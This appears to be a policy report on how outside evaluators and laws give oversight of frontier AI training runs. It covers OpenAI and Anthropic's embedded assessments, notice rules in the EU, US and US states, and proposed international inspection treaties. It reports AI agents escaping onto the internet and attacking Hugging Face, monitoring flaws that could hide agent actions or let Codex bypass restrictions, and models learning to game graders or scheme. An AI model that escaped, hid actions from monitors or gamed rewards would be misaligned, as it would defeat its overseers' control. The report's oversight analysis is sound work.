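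OpenAI initially allowed the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack two days at the company, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request a fuller set of transcripts. But Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

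The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Each would have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day, or about one every seven seconds of an eight-hour day, to get through the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board in six days. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wider access would have given the investigators more to read, so it would have helped only if they had also had more people, more time or better tools.

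A separate pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and became public in October. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring, they found one that could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. Both would matter to inspectors who planned to rely on OpenAI's monitoring records.

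OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expect more transparency in future. They have not verified OpenAI's fixes. They could do so by returning to try the same attacks, and the visit would not need to be timed to any stage of training.

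The researchers were on site for three weeks while OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system, but their review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July. A fixed version is easier to test thoroughly. However, when the results became public on 22 October, they described a version that was three months old.

### OpenAI's first phase of embedded assessments

OpenAI then moved from short pilots to longer assessments that include training itself. It announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. The assessors may get access to training checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task, and may talk with the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

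Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, a form of the scheming that Apollo already tests for. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

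*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that the team can query intermediate checkpoints and read the results of RL runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also promises records of when staff intervened in training, which Apollo had wanted outside evaluators to review. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can come to favour satisfying a grader over doing what users ask as RL progresses. This is another reason to examine several checkpoints, since testing only one would miss the change.

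METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did in training and in tests, and records of what the monitors flagged. METR chooses what to investigate within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

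Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, safety case documentation, and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. This access lets Transluce compare some of the claims in a safety case with the tests behind them, which few outsiders have been able to do.

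Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help find faults and improve the models' behaviour. They may therefore see problems as they arise, but they will also be helping OpenAI build the models. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

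### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, and considers it essential to the pilot. This is a clear improvement on the July pilot, whose evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

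Conversations with staff are harder to use. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team restarted a run nine times to get rid of alarming reasoning. Apollo could publish this if it found the restarts in the intervention records. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

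Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction for studying training, because a model is internal until the developer releases it. The prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so under such terms Transluce could not have published its findings about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

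Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix weaknesses before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that somebody could exploit the next day, but less sense for a finding about how the company trained a model. A delay with no fixed end could keep either kind of finding secret.

### Anthropic's pledge and what followed

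Anthropic promised more extensive access than OpenAI has given so far. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

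ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports Anthropic's statement that access comparable to an employee's would let evaluators "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions behind them. Anthropic was still working out the details at the time.

Accenture also has another business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

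METR, which has fewer commercial ties, joined in October. Six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its models' architecture.

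METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. KPBS reports that METR has disclosed that it receives free computing and that some of its people have close friends or relations at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and people with the right skills have often worked together. They are still a good reason to have more than one evaluator check the same company.

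Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares the team unfavourably with the resident teams that examine large banks. He expects its members to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he isn't neutral about how much checking a company needs, but the six days at OpenAI showed how quickly the material can overwhelm a small team.

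Google and Meta shared internal models with METR in early 2026, but that alone did not place METR's evaluators inside either company. In September, Charnock and colleagues described embedded assessments only at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also reported general support for the idea from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

### Notice, attendance and delay

The table compares what evaluators could learn about a stage beforehand and what they could see of it.

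| Arrangement | People and time | Notice of a stage | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Often 10 to 14 days | Yes, of the release | A nearly finished model |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Not tied to a stage | Part of the internal monitoring system |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | None, as they came afterwards | Records |
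| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two people for three weeks | Not tied to a stage | Code, documents and the monitoring system as of 21 July |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | No announced right to it | Checkpoints, training records and some internal use |
| METR on OpenAI's largest RL run | Not announced | The run was under way or over when OpenAI announced the work | Checkpoints and records |
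| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No announced right to it | Selected models and past transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Probably, since it works on runs in progress | The model's internal calculations during training |
| METR at Anthropic since October | Six people | Possibly, through internal systems | Much of what Anthropic's risk assessors see |

Evaluators who can read the same plans and messages as the staff may not need formal stage notice, because they will learn about an upcoming large RL run when the staff do. Evaluators with access only to approved documents and people will learn about it only if the company tells them. The narrower the evaluators' access, the more they need a rule that requires stage notice.

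These visits would also be too short to cover the whole example run. Six weeks of assessment starting on the first day would include day 29, when the run passes 10^26 operations, but would end with over 100 days of pre-training left. Even Apollo's four months would end before pre-training did. Apollo's six people can put in about 500 working days between them, compared with roughly 30 for the pilot in July and August. That is enough to follow a large part of one run, but only if the run falls within the agreed period.

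No evaluator in the table is known to have the power to delay a run. The evaluators can object, and in some cases publish their objections. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. A stage of training is therefore at best a witness point for these evaluators, and they usually lack the right to advance notice that a witness point should include.

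### GovAI's design for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues describe seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make, and make a recommendation for each. In the table, "model alignment" means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | At least all three |
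| How to gather information | Through systems, staff and documents | The same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long to stay | For a fixed period, for a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to come | When the developer chooses, periodically, at certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, on top of a continuous presence |
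| Which terms to set | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom to alert | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the oversight body, and eventually a government body |

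The presumption in favour of access means that evaluators would receive anything they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, OpenAI decides on each request for more access.

If evaluators were continuously present, advance notice of visits would be largely irrelevant, as it was for the American inspectors at Votkinsk. Evaluators could watch a monitoring system change and then retest it, which the July pilot did not do. They would still need to hear about "material changes" to carry out the recommended investigations, so the access terms should specify which changes a developer must report. Good candidates include a new RL run and a model's first internal use.

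The proposal lets evaluators raise the alarm but doesn't give them a hold point. If they found a serious problem on day 60 of the example run and the board took a week to respond, the chips would do another 2.4×10^25 operations in the meantime. The paper presents its recommendations as a starting point and suggests that embedded evaluators could later check whether companies keep commitments to slow down.

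According to CNA, Reuters has reported that companies fear outside evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing that risk with company devices, supervision, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. American law similarly places a one-year restriction on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. Under strict enough terms, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. On-site work can also be safer than remote testing, which often requires developers to expose access credentials over the internet.

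Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might similarly demand an evaluator's findings. If assessments stay voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out, which is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory for all large developers.

The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. These clauses would make companies more willing to take part, but would also let them suppress the reports that the public most needs to see. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to announce that a company has withdrawn.

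### Does OpenAI's access match its promise?

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

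Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer with a private worry about a run could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

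Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope of METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set procedure to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

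The critics are right that these terms fall short of Altman's promise, and OpenAI doesn't really dispute this in its reply. The access is still unusual, because few outsiders have been able to query intermediate checkpoints of a frontier model or read the records of its largest RL run. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for this reason but insists that it doesn't fulfil the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether access grows as OpenAI says it will.

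### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He says the company told him, only in conversation and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents'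 reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the company has not published the details, which it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep private.

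In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three urged the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement suggests that it did not, although METR got less than it had proposed.

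Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may still discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's terms partly do this. Approved employees know they may talk to Apollo's team, and other employees know that OpenAI will be notified before they do.

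## What notice do laws and voluntary commitments require?

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI learn about a training run only if the company tells them or lets them see its plans. A law could require companies to give notice, but most current laws and bills on advanced AI make developers report a model when they release it, and few require a report before training. Officials who are notified before or during a run can still send someone or ask the developer to keep certain checkpoints, but by the time a model is released, its training is over.

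To see how far apart the two are, suppose the developer in the example run spends 60 days on RL and testing after pre-training ends on day 145, then releases the model on day 205.

### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring notice of training. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's condition for "high-impact capabilities", or after it becomes known that it will. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model meets the condition once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

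A developer normally knows well in advance that a training run will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power in advance. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total computation before a large pre-training run begins, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting the computation it uses, because a change of plan can trigger the duty to notify partway through a run.

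The developer in the example plans 5×10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold, so it can't claim it didn't expect to cross it. If it settles the plan 60 days before the start, its notice is due 46 days before the start. If it settles the plan only on the first day, the notice is due by day 14. By then the run will have done nearly 5×10^25 operations, having passed 10^25 eleven days earlier. Article 52 also requires notice "without delay", which should discourage developers from using the full two weeks, but officials will find that harder to enforce than a date.

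The notice can be brief. The developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures (5.0×10^26 in the example) and explains how it calculated the figure. It may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, though its duties continue while the Commission considers this. Article 52 does not require it to give the start date, the location of the chips or the dates of later stages.

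The developer also gives this notice only once, because the Commission treats RL and other later work by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. This spares both sides a lot of paperwork, but inspectors who wanted to attend the start of a large RL run would have to learn its date some other way.

The EU's notice requirement may not cover prototypes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", which suggests that the duty applies before release. But the AI Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market. A developer that intends to keep a prototype to itself, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, could argue that it owes no notice.

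### What the Commission may inspect

The Commission can follow up a notice with an inspection of the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and independent experts may carry out the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that from 2 August 2026 the Office can demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

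The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. As written, the rules allow more access than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators. Experts may also change the model's internal state during a test, so they could try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

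The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. This is sensible because it keeps the test questions secret. The requirement applies only to the Commission's own access, so the developer can keep recording the training run.

These powers suit a finished model better than a run in progress. The Commission must request access in a formal decision that specifies what it wants and sets a time limit, so the company gets a form of visit notice. The regulation's examples of access don't include training logs or earlier checkpoints, but the list is open-ended, and the Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its life. It could therefore argue that its powers cover the checkpoint from day 29, but it would still need the developer to have kept the file.

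Finding independent experts may be difficult too. The Commission must consider any contract between an expert and an AI company over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against Apollo Research and others that have recently worked inside OpenAI.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent breach of the Act. The regulation's one example is keeping a model off the market. It is less clear whether the Commission could also halt a training run, especially if the chips are outside the EU. At the start of December 2026, these powers were less than four months old and too new to judge by results.

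### Biden's reporting rule and its repeal

For a little over a year, the United States also required companies to report planned runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe how they protected the training and the weights, and give the results of safety tests. They also had to report the location and power of their largest computing clusters, which could have helped officials look for undeclared runs.

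In September 2024, the department proposed making this a quarterly requirement. Each company would have had to report any run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A developer that had planned the example run six months ahead would have reported it at least once before training began. The proposal would not have given officials the right to attend or stop runs.

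The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) dates the revocation to 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Trump's order of June 2026 brought back government testing before release, in a voluntary form, but not the duty to report planned training. PPC Land's description of the order as bringing American policy "full circle" is therefore only partly true.

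### Access in the last month before release

Trump's Executive Order 14409 invites, but does not require, companies to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly explored a stronger measure, a government review before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help.

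Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run them, so the agency could test the model itself. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days and much more limited access.

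But the bill would not let the NSA delay the release. The agency would share guidance, and the company could decide whether to follow it. King & Spalding note that the bill has no provision for tests that take longer than 21 days, and that it was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

In the example, the NSA would get the model by day 184. The run would have passed 10^26 operations 155 days earlier, and it would be too late for the agency to learn anything by watching the training. The agency could still find out whether the model helps people attack computers, which is the bill's main purpose. It would have much less chance of finding out whether the company had trained the model to hide its scheming.

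### Registering the company instead of the run

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill dated July 2026, would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department before developing a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

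The registration lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about its training runs. A registered company could therefore start the example run without mentioning it. Congress could make the registration serve as notice of training by requiring companies to list planned runs on the form and update it when the plans change.

The bill gives officials other ways to learn about a run. Large developers would have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models at least every three months, unless they agreed another reasonable schedule with the department. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. That organisation could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

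The auditor's regular reports would be due only every six months, so the 145 days of pre-training in the example could fall between two of them. But the auditor would work continuously, and would have to send an extra report within a week of deciding that new information or new capabilities had undermined an earlier finding. It would probably hear about a large run from the company's staff, much as a well-placed embedded evaluator would.

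The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development (including training), deployment or internal use if that activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

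This is an emergency power rather than a hold point, because training would continue unless the Secretary intervened. In the example, a 45-day order would hold back about 1.6×10^26 operations, nearly a third of pre-training. The Secretary could use the power only after learning of the danger, most likely from an auditor or an incident report, because no rule would require advance notice of the run.

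The Great American AI Act, an earlier proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also have relied on auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes this discussion draft as requiring all large developers to be audited every six months. The draft had no registration requirement, but it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. Federal law might then stop a state from requiring notice of training without itself requiring that notice.

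### State laws and incident reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois' SB 315, which lawmakers approved in 2026, also focus on release. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that all three use a threshold of 10^26 operations and require a public report before or when a company deploys a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois also require them to keep filings on their ownership and business up to date, similar to the registration in the FRONTIER Act.

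None of the three gives inspectors the power to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in the newer state bills it compared. Legislators dropped a requirement to use outside assessors from the final California and New York laws, while Illinois kept a requirement for independent audits.

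Of the disclosures these laws require, incident reports are the most likely to reach officials during training. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a report is a kind of unscheduled stage notice, and how useful it is depends on how the law defines an incident.

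The Hugging Face case shows that whether a developer must report an incident can depend on how the law defines one. State laws generally require actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, so they would probably not have required a report when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes "loss of control" of a model, even without harm. If the May escape had met that definition, a report within 72 hours could have reached officials about six weeks before the attack.

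### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

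The accord acquired dates on 3 December, when administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
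- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

These dates apply to the companies, not to particular runs. If the example run had started on 1 December 2026, it would have passed 10^26 operations on 30 December, the day before the deadline for hiring an auditor. By the deadline for minimum standards, pre-training would have been about 42% complete.

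None of the milestones involves telling the government about a planned run. An external auditor could still learn a lot if its contract covers training. The focus on models' unexpected access to other systems responds directly to the kind of behaviour OpenAI's agents showed. But CNA's account of the meeting doesn't mention what the auditor may see, or whom it should tell if a company refuses to cooperate.

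### When officials would hear about the example run

The table applies the rules to the example, with release on day 205. It assumes that the developer is large enough for every rule to apply and that the bills have become law.

| Rule | What triggers notice | Who hears | What they hear | When | Right to inspect or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passing 10^25 operations, or expecting to | European Commission | Estimated compute and the method behind it | By day 14 at the latest, if the developer knows its plan by day 0 | Can inspect the model and keep it off the market |
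| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal (never final) | A run above 10^26 operations within six months | Commerce Department | Planned and current runs, then answers to questions | Normally before day 0 | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Planned release | Federal government | The model itself | Day 175 at the earliest | Can test, but not stop |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Planned release | NSA | Weights and supporting software | By day 184 | Can test, but not stop |
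| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developing any frontier model, then deployment | Commerce Department and the public | Company details, then a report on the model | Company details before day 0, model report by day 205 | Auditors can inspect, and the Secretary can suspend development in an emergency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Deployment | The public | A report on the model | By day 205 | Auditors can inspect |
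| California, New York and Illinois | Deployment | The public | A report on the model | By day 205 | Independent audits in Illinois |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Calendar dates | The company's auditor and board | Whatever they agree with the company | No date tied to the run | External auditor, with no announced power to stop |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also usually apply at release, when certain services offered to the public must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to manage risks throughout the life of systems trained above a compute threshold and to report the results to the science ministry. These duties do not require developers to announce a training run before it starts.

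Lawmakers have good practical reasons to prefer notice of release. A company can hardly release a model in secret, so officials will usually notice if it failed to report, and a moderate fine may be enough to deter companies from skipping the report. Officials have no comparable way to notice an unreported training run. Companies also tend to object less when the required report resembles what they already publish. But with notice of release, officials hear about a run months after they could have asked for a checkpoint or a look at the safeguards.

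The rules' penalties vary as much as their deadlines. Under the EU's 3% ceiling, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. If the company had only a 10% chance of being caught, Avenhaus's condition implies that the maximum fine would deter it from hiding a run only if the run were worth less than about $67 million to it, which is a small gain for a frontier developer.

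The FRONTIER Act would penalize developing a model without registration at $10,000 a day, or $1.45 million over the example's pre-training. That is about 0.15% of the $1 billion in AI spending over three years that qualifies a company as large. A developer would hardly notice the expense, though it might care more about the publicity. Ignoring an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations.

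## What do proposed inspection regimes ask for, and what would they cost?

Under most current laws, officials hear about a model only after its training is over. Researchers have proposed regimes that would give inspectors earlier notice, a presence on site or the power to stop a run, mostly as part of an agreement between the United States and China. These regimes would cost money because they would leave chips idle and require skilled staff. They would also expose secrets, which is more likely than the expense to make a government refuse them.

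### Declaring a run to a rival

Daley's essay on arms control and AI, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began. A run of that size would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and monitors could follow it. Neither side would have to limit its development, but each would have warning of the other's large runs.

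National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. It would ask for a visit, under managed access, only if something looked wrong. The two states would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and its consequences.

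A single country could start with something similar. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that governments might first require notice of the largest runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their approval, as they do for rocket launches. Once approval was required, the start of a run would be a hold point. Regulators would halt unreported runs and could refuse uncooperative companies large numbers of advanced chips. Being refused those chips would be a much bigger threat to a frontier developer than a fine of $10,000 a day.

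Belfield expected the extra burden to be small because companies already planned and assessed their largest runs, which they did only once or twice a year. That was reasonable for pre-training in 2024 but is less convincing for reinforcement learning (RL), since a company may start many RL runs in a year and change its plans for them at short notice.

### Inspectors inside the company

Under the whole-lab inspection proposal from AI Frontiers, the United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's AI companies. The proposal doesn't depend on advance notice, because inspectors who can read a company's logs and messages would know about a large run before it started. They could identify the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether any involved forbidden research. They could also check how long AI agents worked without supervision and how much a model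 improved during post-training.

The inspectors would have read-only access to the systems, so they couldn't stop a run themselves. But AI Frontiers proposes letting them bar a model from deployment if its post-training broke the agreed limits.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest rules. Its draft treaty would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The example run is 500 times the upper limit, so it would be illegal. Its 100,000 chips would pass the lower limit in about four minutes and the upper one in about seven hours, so an inspector who arrived the next morning would be too late. This is why the draft makes the start of a run a hold point.

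Before the run started, the developer would have to hand over its compute estimate and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, and could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. It would also approve a set of small changes in advance, which the developer would report as it made them. That is a sensible way to handle engineers' frequent changes, though a run with 28 starts in ten days would create a lot of work for the inspectors.

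The draft also provides for continuous on-site checks of what chips are doing at every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power meters and re-execution, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose work the inspectors could not verify. Owners would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips so that inspectors could watch the transfer.

For suspected secret sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. While they wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would stop somebody from driving away with the chips, but not from deleting a file or sending it over a network. A bigger weakness is that each challenge needs the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an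 inspection of itself.

A lighter design would assign inspectors to each large run and let them pause it, subject to appeal by the developer, if the model seemed too dangerous for the precautions in place. A rule could also reserve a fixed share of the run's compute for the inspectors' tests, so that the developer couldn't leave them too little. In the example, 1% would be 5×10^24 operations, or about a day and a half of the whole cluster's time. This design depends on the inspectors' discretion, and when a pause costs millions of dollars a day, an inspector with ambiguous evidence will be under great pressure to let the run continue.

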